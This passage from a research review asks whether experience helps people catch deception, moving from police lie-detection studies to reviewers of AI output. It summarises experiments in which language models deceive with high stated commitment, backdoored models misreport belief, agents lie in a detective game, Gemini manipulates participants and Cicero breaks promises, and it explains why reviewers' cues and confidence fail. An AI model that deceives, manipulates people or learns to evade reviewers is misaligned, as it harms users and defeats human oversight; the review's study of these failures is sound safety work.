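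People who knew more about the cues rated true accounts as slightly more credible. The correlation was 0.136 for true accounts, so knowledge accounted for less than 2% of the variation in those ratings, and 0.009 for invented ones. When people had to answer "truthful" or "deceptive", knowledge had no statistically significant link with accuracy on either kind of account, although the link for true accounts was close to significant. Participants as a group could not tell the two apart. They recognised 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies, which is slightly worse than chance overall.

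An earlier study by Bogaard and Meijer, with students and police officers, found the same pattern in credibility ratings, so the small link with truths may be real. They plausibly suggest that it arises because most well-supported verbal cues are signs of honesty, such as rich detail, and a judge who knows these cues can recognise an account that has them, whereas lies take more varied forms. Recognising honest material is less useful to a reviewer than recognising lies, because the reviewer's job is to catch what is misleading.

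### When experience does produce expertise

Some experts do have remarkable intuition, so experience must build skill in some occupations. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who make good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they report that they expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

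One account treats skilled intuition as recognition. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the signs they had been using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The nurses had seen many sick babies and had soon learned which ones were infected.

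Kahneman and Klein draw two conditions from such cases. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, even if the expert can't name them. The expert also needs long practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Share trading fails the first condition, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed the price.

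Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already used such differences between tasks to explain why some researchers thought experts impressive and others, who had studied different occupations, thought them poor. He listed livestock judges, test pilots and accountants among the good performers, and court judges and intelligence analysts among the poor ones, though people might expect those last two groups to be good at spotting deception. Auditors appeared on both lists. They can be skilled with hard figures, such as money owed by customers, and much weaker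 with softer evidence, such as indications of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is typical of professionals. So a reviewer's success at one part of a job is poor evidence of skill at the other parts.

#### A police interviewer

Police interviewers who judge suspects by their manner and their story have trouble learning from experience because the cues are weak, and proof of which statements were lies often comes late, goes to a colleague or never turns up.

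The feedback that does arrive is also selective. Suppose an interviewer hears nothing more about the suspects she believes, and learns about the ones she disbelieves only when evidence convicts them. Every outcome she hears about will confirm her suspicions, even if her judgement is no better than chance, so she could grow steadily more confident over twenty years of work.

People who get so little feedback at work still respond to roughly the right cues. Hartwig and Bond suggest that ordinary life may provide enough feedback. Everyone hears thousands of mostly true statements and sometimes discovers a lie, which could build up a sense of what honest accounts are like. Nobody has shown that people learn the cues this way, but it would help explain why officers and students perform alike, since both would have learned most of what can be learned from the faint cues before the officers joined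 the police. Hartwig and Bond also wonder, though they did not test it, whether the job might make the stereotype of the fidgeting liar more prominent in officers' minds and so make their judgements worse.

#### A person reviewing AI output

Reviewers may have even weaker cues when they read a language model's answer. Human liars may give themselves away because inventing a story is hard or because they don't know the subject. A language model can write a detailed account of something that never happened as smoothly as an account of something that did, so detail is weak evidence that the account is true.

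Training an AI system on raters' marks can further weaken the cues that reviewers rely on. The system may learn to sound competent and certain whether or not it is right, which, in the lens model's terms, lowers the validity of those cues. Human liars practise too, but they don't get thousands of graded attempts at convincing the same kind of judge.

A log that contradicts a coding agent's report, a citation to a court case that does not exist, and a program that crashes are all high-validity cues, much better than anything in a suspect's face. But the reviewer has to look for such cues and know where to look.

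Feedback varies just as much. A programmer who runs code may learn within seconds that it fails. Someone who rates two answers to a history question usually never finds out which was right. A person who approves an agent's commands may hear about a mistake weeks later, and one who refuses a command may never know whether it was dangerous. Where misleading items are rare, reviewers also see few examples to learn from. Even a well-trained intuition can go out of date when models change, because a sign that exposed one model's errors may be absent from its successor's.

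These conditions are more useful than job titles for predicting when expertise will help. It should help when the reviewer can check something and has often found out soon afterwards whether earlier checks were right. A programmer reviewing code that she can run meets both conditions. If she has only an agent's own account of why it deleted a file, and no log to consult, she meets neither, and her years of programming may help her little more than a detective's years of interviewing would.

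## Does a reviewer's confidence show that the judgement is right?

In lie detection, confidence has turned out to be a very poor guide to accuracy. If reviewers were well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right, an organisation could send doubtful cases to a second person and, when reviewers disagreed, give the most weight to whoever was surest. Some alignment researchers have proposed weighting the ratings that train a model by the raters' confidence.

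DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, combined 18 independent samples of people who judged whether others were lying and rated their own confidence. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04, which is not reliably different from zero. Even if the true correlation is 0.04, choosing the more confident of two judges would pick the more accurate one about 51 times in 100.

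The more confident judges were, the more they tended to believe what they heard, whether or not it was true. In an Italian experiment, Curci, Lanciano and colleagues showed 50 volunteers ten interviews each (*Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview*, 2019). Higher confidence went with higher accuracy when the interviewee was honest and with lower accuracy when the interviewee was lying, which we would expect if people feel most confident when they believe someone.

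If the people who review AI output are similar to each other, they will often be confident when they approve a misleading item. A rule that calls for a second reviewer only when the first is unsure would let those items through.

### Confident people and confident verdicts

The usual correlation between confidence and accuracy compares people with one another, so it can miss differences among one person's verdicts. A habitually confident judge may be no more accurate than a hesitant one, even if both are right more often on the verdicts they feel surest about. *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* makes this objection to the older research and reports that high-confidence verdicts were more accurate than low-confidence ones.

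Signal detection theory predicts this result. Compared with items near their threshold for suspicion, reviewers should be more confident and make fewer mistakes on items far from it, because the distributions of honest and deceptive items overlap least there.

A judge's confidence is better evidence of accuracy when the judge's sensitivity (d′) is higher. Suppose half the statements are lies, the threshold sits midway between the two curves, and confidence depends only on distance from the threshold. Even under these ideal assumptions, a judge with the laboratory average d′ of 0.24 would be right about 55% of the time overall and about 64% of the time on the most confident 5% of verdicts. With a d′ of 0.8, roughly what British officers achieved with recordings of real suspects, the figures would be 66% and 88%.

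Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2022), in *The confidence‐accuracy relation*, reanalysed 12 lie detection studies with 2,817 participants. They found no relationship between confidence and accuracy in any of the studies, whichever of the earlier researchers' measures they used. The two papers therefore disagree on the evidence. One possible explanation is that temperament and readiness to believe also affect confidence, and easily hide any effect of the faint signs that most lies give.

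A few studies do link confidence to accuracy. The meta-analysis of 45 experiments on children's lies, summarised by Palo Alto University, found a small positive correlation between adults' confidence and their accuracy. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, where 22 interviewers questioned the suspects themselves, the correlation was 0.47. That is large, but each interviewer conducted only four or five interviews, and with so few interviewers the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.74. The more confident interviewers also tended to be more accurate only relative to the rest of the group, which as a whole recognised just 40% of the guilty suspects.

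### Are police officers more confident, and with reason?

Police officers often feel surer of their verdicts than laypeople do. Masip and Herrero (2017), in *Examining police officers' response bias in judging veracity*, tested this in Spain with 77 students, 108 novice officers and 102 officers with about 22 years' service on average. Everyone read ten short stories in which a person denied doing something wrong. Each story contained one piece of evidence that the person was lying and one that the person was honest, and the researchers chose stories that a separate group of students had found about equally believable either way.

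On a five-point scale, the officers' confidence averaged 3.31 and the students' 3.12, a modest difference (d = 0.34). Both pieces of evidence were on the page and pointed in opposite directions, so nobody could have justified extra confidence by spotting something others had missed. The officers were also more suspicious than the students, but only in stories about police matters such as arson or murder. In stories about infidelity or a cancelled holiday, they were still more confident but no more suspicious.

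Police work may not fully explain the gap. Only 17% of the students were men, compared with 87% of the experienced officers, and DePaulo and colleagues had found that men are more confident than women when they judge lies. The experienced officers were also about twice the students' age.

Findings differ on whether confidence grows with years of service. Among the Dutch officers Bogaard and colleagues surveyed, self-rated skill rose only weakly with service (a correlation of 0.21). In an earlier Spanish experiment, *Experienced and novice officers’ generalized communication suspicion and veracity judgments* (2016), experienced officers were more confident than novices, who were no more confident than people outside the police. But in Masip and Herrero's study, the novices were almost as confident as the veterans, although about half the novices had less than a year in the job. These studies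 compared different officers at one point in time, so they can't separate the effects of experience from those of age, or from the possibility that less confident officers leave.

#### Investigator bias

Confidence does more damage when the reviewer also leans towards one answer. *He's guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002) described such a leaning among police, termed investigator bias. The study compared the verdicts of 44 experienced investigators from Florida and Ontario with those of 40 students. Both groups watched a video of eight men denying a crime, four of whom were guilty. Half the students had learned the Reid technique, a widely taught police method that includes reading suspects' behaviour for signs of lying.

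Training and experience made people more suspicious but no more accurate. The investigators were also more confident than the students. Kassin and colleagues report that in the original experiment with these recordings, the trained students were less accurate and more confident than the untrained ones.

An investigator who decides that a suspect is lying may then conduct an interrogation that presumes guilt. A confident investigator has little reason to look for evidence of innocence.

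Correcting a reviewer's bias does not necessarily correct their confidence. When Kassin and colleagues asked people to tell true confessions from false ones, police were more confident than students but generally less accurate. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants how many of the confessions were false. This removed the officers' bias towards believing in guilt, but their confidence stayed high. Telling reviewers how common misleading items are may therefore change how often they flag an item without making their confidence more trustworthy.

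Confidence in one's knowledge of how liars behave can be just as misplaced. *Beliefs, confidence, and attribution bias regarding deception cues in police officers* (2025) compared 124 officers with 182 laypeople and found that the two groups held similarly inaccurate beliefs about the signs of lying. Participants who were more confident that these signs were valid expected liars to show them more often. Participants also expected strangers to avert their eyes and shift posture more often than they themselves or people close to them would. Someone with these beliefs would see many apparent signs of lying in a stranger, and could take each one as evidence that the person was lying. But the study measured beliefs, and did not test whether the most confident participants were worse at judging actual lies.

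### When confidence does carry information

An eyewitness's confidence, by contrast, can be informative. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) argue that researchers and lawyers have underrated eyewitness evidence because they looked at whom a witness picked from a line-up without considering how sure the witness was. They say the choice and the confidence together are highly reliable, provided that nothing has contaminated them. A witness who saw the culprit clearly has a strong memory to compare with the faces in the line-up, so a strong feeling of recognition is itself evidence. Someone watching a stranger talk about capital punishment has no similar memory to compare with what they see.

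Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for expert intuition, valid cues and good feedback, help explain the difference. When valid cues exist, an item with strong cues can feel clearer than one with weak cues, so confidence can match the strength of the evidence. Feedback then teaches people how often they are right when they feel a given level of confidence. Before running each program, a programmer might write down how likely she thinks it is to work. If she gives 50 programs a 90% chance of working and 20 fail, she learns that her "90%" means about 60% and can adjust. An interviewer who rarely learns which suspects lied can't make that correction.

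The review procedure can also provide cues. For instance, judges' confident verdicts have proved more reliable after a debate, perhaps because an opponent has already pointed out the weak points. A reviewer who says "I'm sure, because the log shows no test run" also deserves more weight than one who only says "I'm sure", because a colleague can check the stated reason.

### Weighting three reviewers' votes

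Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on whether each of a coding agent's reports is misleading. Half the reports are, and the reviewers make mistakes independently. Ana always says she is 90% sure of her vote. Ben and Chloe always say they are 70% sure, and each is right 70% of the time.

A simple majority vote counts everyone equally. A weighted vote gives more influence to confident reviewers, and if their stated confidence is accurate, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds of being right:

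weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the stated probability of being right. Ana's weight is 2.20, and the other two have 0.85 each, or 1.69 together. The panel therefore always reaches Ana's judgement, even when both of the others disagree with her, so the weighted panel is exactly as accurate as she is.

If Ana really is right 90% of the time, this is an improvement. In a majority vote, Ben and Chloe would sometimes outvote her when she was right. The majority succeeds when Ana is right and at least one of the others agrees, or when Ana is wrong and both of the others are right:

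0.90 × 0.91 + 0.10 × 0.49 = 0.87

Now suppose that Ana is just as confident but right only half the time. The weighted panel follows her, so it too is right only half the time, while the majority vote is still right 70% of the time.

| | Majority vote | Weighted by stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is right 90% of the time | 87% | 90% |
| Ana is right 50% of the time | 70% | 50% |

Weighting gains 3 percentage points if Ana is calibrated and loses 20 if she isn't. In this example, it beats a plain majority only if she is right more than about 84% of the time. Weighting would compare better if Ben and Chloe were less accurate, because ignoring them would lose less.

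An organisation that has checked Ana's past verdicts can put her measured accuracy into the formula instead of her stated confidence. If her accuracy is 50%, her weight is zero. Without such a record, equal votes are the safer choice, especially if the most confident person on the panel is also the most senior. Neither method helps much when all three reviewers fall for the same misleading answer, because the calculation depends on their mistakes being independent.

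### How sure the AI sounds

People reviewing AI can also be confident in a wrong judgement, as self-assured users were when they missed a deceptive agent. They also have to decide how much weight to give the confidence an AI system displays, as jurors do with a witness. *Using Witness Confidence Can Impair the Ability to Detect Deception* describes experiments in which mock jurors watched two confident and two hesitant witnesses, with one of each kind lying. Confidence therefore didn't help identify the liars, and jurors who relied on it could do worse.

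In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) distinguished two meanings of "confidence" in language models. After each answer, they asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct (its "reported belief") and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (its "commitment"). Both are the model's own ratings from 0 to 1, and they may not reflect what goes on inside it.

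Models' deceptive answers scored higher for commitment than for belief. In one set of ethical dilemmas, the researchers told a model called Qwen to give false answers that appeared honest. These answers averaged 0.44 for commitment and 0.07 for belief. When the researchers also told Qwen to express maximum certainty, commitment rose to 0.85 while belief stayed low at 0.05. Qwen and another model, GLM, also scored higher for commitment than for belief in tests that put them under pressure but did not ask for falsehoods, though the gap was smaller.

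Asad and colleagues studied how such answers come across to readers. They recruited undergraduate and graduate student volunteers from computer science, electrical and computer engineering, and political science, all of whom were familiar with language models and completed two tutorials first. In one task, 22 of them labelled answers as deceptive, non-deceptive or unclear, rated their confidence in the label as low, medium or high, and rated how confident the model sounded. The researchers removed the unclear items and analysed the remaining 231.

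Annotators rated the answers they labelled deceptive as sounding almost as confident as the rest, with averages of 7.44 and 7.85 respectively on a ten-point scale. How confident an answer sounded would therefore have given a reviewer very little help in identifying deceptive answers. The model's reported commitment had a correlation of 0.32 with how confident it sounded, so reported commitment partly reflects something that readers notice.

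These figures cannot show whether the annotators' confidence was justified. That would require knowing which answers really were deceptive, and Asad and colleagues say that no such ground truth exists. They used the majority human label as the standard for testing an automatic monitor, a second AI model that looked for deception. When the monitor flagged an answer, people agreed 94% of the time. But two of the AI judges they compared gave the same label to only about 70% of a sample of 600 answers, so some cases were evidently debatable. The annotators also saw the model's written reasoning, which ordinary users would not have. All the annotators were students, so the result is little evidence of how experienced reviewers would do.

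In a second, more direct test of influence, annotators read two deceptive answers to the same prompt and chose the one more likely to affect their own thinking. They picked the answer with higher commitment in 37 of 47 comparisons (79%), excluding ties and pairs with equal commitment. One answer in each pair came from the ordinary version of Qwen and the other from a version with extra training on unethical choices, so other differences between the answers may have made one more persuasive. The extra training had also raised the model's commitment without a similar rise in its reported belief, although the training examples never mentioned confidence.

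A reviewer might therefore learn more by asking a model how likely its answer is to be true than by noticing how firmly it argues. In the tests that did not request falsehoods, Qwen and GLM reported less belief in a randomly chosen deceptive answer than in a randomly chosen non-deceptive one 72% to 88% of the time. The method failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a hidden trigger appeared, such as a woman's name in the prompt. Two of those models rated their false answers as about 85% likely to be true.

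## Can people tell when an AI is lying to them or manipulating them?

Nearly all the research on catching liars concerns human liars. A language model has no face or voice to give it away and no punishment to fear. It also doesn't have to remember its story, because its input includes the whole conversation so far each time it answers. But a reviewer can question it for hours and often check what it says. Some of these differences don't affect the older findings, while others limit how far those findings apply to language models.

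Not being able to see a face matters least, since people who read transcripts of human liars detect lies about as well as people who see and hear them. A reasonable first guess is that people who read AI text detect lies with the same modest accuracy.

Fear and effort produce some of the few cues that human liars give, and an AI lacks both, so we should be more pessimistic about people's ability to detect its lies. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, asked people and a language model, Llama 3.3, to rewrite personal stories so that a program trained to separate true stories from invented ones would misclassify them. Each had up to ten tries per story. The model made 91% of the invented stories pass as true, compared with 53% for people. It made only 4% of the true stories look invented,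 compared with 52% for people. The model seems to add general marks of truthfulness to whatever it writes. The study tested a program, but a human reader who relies on wording would face the same problem.

Reviewers can question an AI and check its claims, which helps them detect deception. Most judges in older research could do neither, so its findings apply less well to reviewers. A reviewer can also ask a model the same question in twenty conversations that share no memory and compare the answers, which a detective can't do with a suspect. The laboratory average is a poor guide to how well someone who works this way would do.

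One weakness of experiments on lying AI is that researchers usually tell the model to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the model may then be playing a character, without trying to make anyone believe something false. A model that learned to mislead because raters rewarded misleading answers might show different signs of deception, or fewer.

### Questioning two agents when one may lie

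In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) turned the problem of spotting a lying AI into a detective game and ran it for three days at an Italian science festival. The player reads a short case, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's own account, and questions two AI agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One is instructed always to tell the truth. The other is guilty in the story and may lie whenever lying helps. Each tries to persuade the player to shut down the other. The player can ask each agent up to four questions before choosing which one to shut down.

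Players finished 415 games and chose correctly in 235 of them, or 56.6%. This looks a little better than the 54% average for human lies, but the task is easier in one respect. A player who compares two agents, knowing that exactly one may lie, loses nothing by being too trusting in general. Signal detection theory can correct for this. For a choice between two, if players don't favour either position,

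d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

which gives about 0.24, the same as the laboratory average for human liars. The match is partly luck, since with 415 games the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.41. But these players could ask questions, and they still did not clearly beat people who had only watched a recording.

Asking more questions didn't help either. Players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Most players asked both agents much the same questions, which made no reliable difference. In 37% of games the player accused an agent outright, and accuracy in those games was 51%, compared with 60% in the rest. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Candussio and colleagues suggest that players who made accusations had already formed a theory and were trying to confirm it, and that the accusation gave the agent a chance to deny it convincingly.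 Questions about details of the case, such as timestamps and access logs, did no better, perhaps because both agents knew the same facts. Players couldn't check the answers against a real log, so the game didn't test the best method a reviewer has.

The deceptive agent's answers did contain clues, though. They were slightly shorter, averaging 71 words against 75. The agent hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful agent, and it was less helpful, turning questions back on the player three times as often. A simple statistical formula using these features and the number of ellipses picked the deceptive agent in 75.6% of games, equivalent to a d′ of about 1. Choosing the agent that used fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time.

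This differs from the usual result with human liars, whose cues are so faint that using them perfectly would hardly help. In RogueAI the cues were fairly good, but the players missed them. That is understandable, because at those rates an average of 1.2 out of four answers from the deceptive agent would be hedged, compared with 0.7 out of four from the truthful agent, and that difference is hard to notice in a single game. The formula was fitted to hundreds of games labeled with the right answer. Someone who had studied many such transcripts might have learned the same signs, so familiarity with AI output could plausibly help more here than years of interviewing suspects. Nobody has tested that, and the signs come from one model, speaking Italian, in three invented cases. Developers could also train models not to show them.

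Candussio and colleagues did not record players' occupations or how much they had used chatbots, so the results can't show how any detectives or heavy chatbot users among the 415 players performed.

### How often a model manipulates and how far people move

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, how often people changed their beliefs or acted.

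Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Most then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. One version was told to use manipulative tactics. Another was given the same kind of goal without any mention of those tactics, and was told not to deceive or invent facts. A comparison group instead read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards everyone could back their opinion with an action, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

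The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming an outside group. They counted tactics only in the policy conversations. An AI judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The table, calculated from the reported counts, shows how many people changed sides after the model or the cards argued against their starting view.

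| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| AI with a hidden goal | 46% | 62% | 41% |
| AI told to manipulate | 49% | 65% | 55% |

In policy and finance, talking to the model made a large difference, while telling it to manipulate people added only about three points, which could be chance. The model's effects with and without this instruction differed reliably in three of the 12 comparisons of belief and behaviour: both belief measures in health, and the strengthening of an existing preference in finance. In health, the model without the instruction changed minds no better than the cards did. Effects on behaviour were smaller. The model made people more willing to sign a policy petition and to stake money on their investment choice, but had no reliable effect on either health action.

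A reviewer who counts manipulative phrases would therefore estimate a conversation's influence poorly. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to influence people, while those that blamed outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to. Some phrases may even backfire, but these are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The figures in these studies also include persuasion by sound argument, so they don't measure manipulation alone.

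Akbulut and colleagues compared three countries and found many differences, especially between India and the other two. They also asked participants how familiar they were with AI and, in the finance studies, tested their financial knowledge, but their main analyses did not compare people by AI familiarity, financial knowledge or occupation.

The check on the AI judge included one small comparison involving experts. Professors who study manipulation and influence labelled some of the harder replies, and so did laypeople. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the professors' agreement was −0.05 with laypeople and only 0.15 with the AI judge. Experts and laypeople therefore seem to judge difficult cases differently, but this doesn't show that the experts were right, because there was no independent answer to compare their labels with.

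#### Noticing and resisting

People often find an AI agent helpful even when it is manipulating them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), between 76% and 87% of participants rated agents with hidden aims as helpful, not far below the 87% to 98% for a neutral agent. The researchers did not ask participants directly about ulterior motives, but 13% to 29% mentioned some sign of them in financial conversations. Only 8% to 10% did in emotional ones.

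Asking people to look for manipulation does not necessarily help. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot whose replies included scripted tricks, such as flattery and favouring a brand. Participants could flag suspicious replies, and four of the five groups had a tool that briefed or warned them about such tricks, but 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative replies.

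Noticing manipulation did not necessarily protect people from it. Those who were better at spotting misinformation flagged slightly more tricks (a correlation of 0.19), but they were no less likely to follow the chatbot's recommendations. Participants flagged replies in which the chatbot presented itself as human-like more than three times as often as flattery, yet they went along with the chatbot about equally often in both cases. A professional who is good at naming tactics could therefore still be influenced by them. This matters less for an auditor who reads someone else's conversation and has no decision to make in it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests another approach, an interface that discloses the manipulation.

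### Advisers that are wrong every time

Reviewers usually deal with the same system repeatedly, so they might learn from its record whether to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got about half right. They then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. Depending on the participant, the adviser was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all four. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

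The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in that last conversation. The top two rows come from the first two experiments, where the participant felt unsure about the last question. The bottom two rows come from the third experiment, where the participant was right and about 95% confident, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer.

| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
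|---|---|---|
| Unsure, saw the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, did not see them | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and right, saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and right, did not see them | 38% | 48% |

When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied less on the bad adviser. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce their reliance on it (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). This fits Kahneman and Klein's argument that people need prompt, clear feedback to build skill. If the finding also holds for professionals, an analyst who never learns which of a model's answers were wrong may trust it just as much after a year of mistakes.

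Without feedback, participants in the second experiment still guessed that the good adviser had been wrong less often than the bad one, but they followed both equally. Even with feedback, unsure participants took the bad adviser's advice 61% of the time in the last conversation, perhaps because they felt they had nothing better to rely on. They later rated that adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were initially 50% confident were about as easy to talk into a false answer as a true one, but that at 90% confidence, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points.

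People were also bad at working out why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, participants with the bad adviser gave nearly equal ratings to the explanations that it had made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). The difference matters to an auditor, who would correct an honest mistake but would have reason to recheck everything else the system has done after a deliberate one. Detectives judge motive as part of their job, so lie-catching expertise might help here, but the experiments recorded no participants from such jobs.

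#### People and models arguing for false answers

The fourth experiment, with 263 online participants, compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions. Participants adopted the model's answer in 83% of all conversations and the human's in 65%. In the final conversation, human advisers who argued for a true answer succeeded 65% of the time, and those who argued for a false one succeeded 33% of the time. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with a true answer and 63% with a false one. Arguing for a false answer thus seemed to reduce the human advisers' success more than the model's, although this difference could be due to chance.

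Human advisers were worst at defending false answers when they had originally chosen the true one, succeeding in only 26% of those cases. Knowing that they were arguing for something false may have made them less convincing, and a model may not be affected in the same way.

GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned its position when it had to defend a falsehood, especially late in a session or when the participant disagreed. On the questions used in the fourth experiment, it had abandoned false positions in 4.6% of conversations. GPT-5 never abandoned a position in 702 conversations, so a reviewer who had learned to keep pressing GPT-4.5 until it backed down would have found that this didn't work on GPT-5.

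#### Did knowledge protect anyone?

The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university. None of the four experiments compared occupations, but participants rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher gave more accurate answers before talking to the adviser, but were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. The adviser's success rate was about four percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in this trait.

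That is weak evidence against the value of subject expertise in general. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", and the questions were puzzles, so the result may not apply to a radiologist reading a scan or an engineer reviewing code. The result does suggest that a little knowledge of a subject isn't much protection against a fluent argument. Participants also had no financial incentive to answer correctly, which may have made them more willing to give way.

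### Has anyone tested police, analysts, negotiators or writers?

A search of preprints found no experiment that exposed police officers, intelligence analysts, professional negotiators or writers to a lying or manipulative AI and compared them with laypeople. A journal or government report outside that search may contain one. For now, claims about whether these professionals would do better than laypeople rest on the older studies of human liars and on experiments with the general public.

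The closest evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. In 2022, Meta built Cicero, an AI that plays the game. Its developers tried to make it honest, but *AI Deception* (2023) documents games in which it made promises it never meant to keep and falsely claimed to have a girlfriend.

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues recruited players from Diplomacy forums for 24 games against Cicero and one another. The players' hobby involves a lot of bluffing, and they knew that some opponents were machines. They labelled each message they sent or received as true or a lie.

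Players called 14.4% of Cicero's messages lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. Yet Cicero seems to have been more honest, breaking a stated commitment to a human in 0.76% of its messages, while humans broke commitments to each other in 1.5% of theirs. These rates are a rough measure of lying, because the program that counted broken commitments was often wrong and a broken commitment is not always a lie. Still, they suggest that the players became more suspicious of the machine without having more reason to be, as some police officers do with suspects.

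The Diplomacy players were no better than laypeople at detecting human lies. Senders admitted telling other people 45 lies, and the recipients caught five of them while wrongly flagging about 157 honest messages. Their hit rate was 11% and their false alarm rate was 7%, which gives a d′ of about 0.25. This is again close to the laboratory average, though with only five catches the true figure could be much higher or lower. The study had no newcomers to Diplomacy for comparison.

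Wongkamjan and colleagues compared players who had faced Cicero before with those who had not. The returning players were better at working out which opponents were machines, but the researchers did not compare how well the two groups could tell when Cicero was lying.

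## Does knowing the subject protect a reviewer from a misleading AI?

Unlike people judging videotaped liars, doctors who read a scan with an AI's suggestion beside it have the evidence in front of them, so they can ignore the suggestion. If subject expertise protects anyone from a misleading AI, it should protect these doctors. Medicine also suits experiments because researchers can give the same cases to people with different amounts of training and make the AI wrong on purpose.

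### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the findings are. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

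| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still misjudged more than half of those mammograms.

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. An employer who tested reviewers with a system that rarely errs would therefore see little benefit from experience. If one suggestion in 100 were wrong, these figures imply that the inexperienced group would be 79.1% accurate overall and the very experienced group 81.9%, and nearly all of that gap would remain if the system were never wrong. The employer can find out who is able to resist wrong suggestions only by including some in the test.

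According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, the researchers acknowledged that they did not compare these results with readings done without AI. We therefore can't tell how many of the radiologists' errors the AI's suggestions caused, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the answers. The high error rate could have made the radiologists less accurate than they would be at work, because they had more chances to go wrong, or more accurate, because they had more reason to become suspicious.

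*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) did include readings without AI. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI program in routine use and once without it. In half of the scans, the program had made a real mistake, marking something harmless as an aneurysm.

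The inexperienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm at the wrongly marked spots in 19 of 30 readings without the program, but in only 7 of 30 with it. With the program, they recommended a follow-up scan in 21 readings, up from 9. Board-certified radiologists went from 18 certain readings to 14, a drop that could be due to chance, and specialists in brain imaging were certain in 19 readings both times.

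The program also helped the inexperienced group, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Deferring to a good system can be sensible for reviewers who know little, but it can mislead them when the system is wrong.

Each group in this experiment had only three members, so one unusually independent specialist could account for much of the result. Two radiologists also said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. An expert who recognises an AI's error may therefore still not overrule it.

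#### Written cases and a poor adviser

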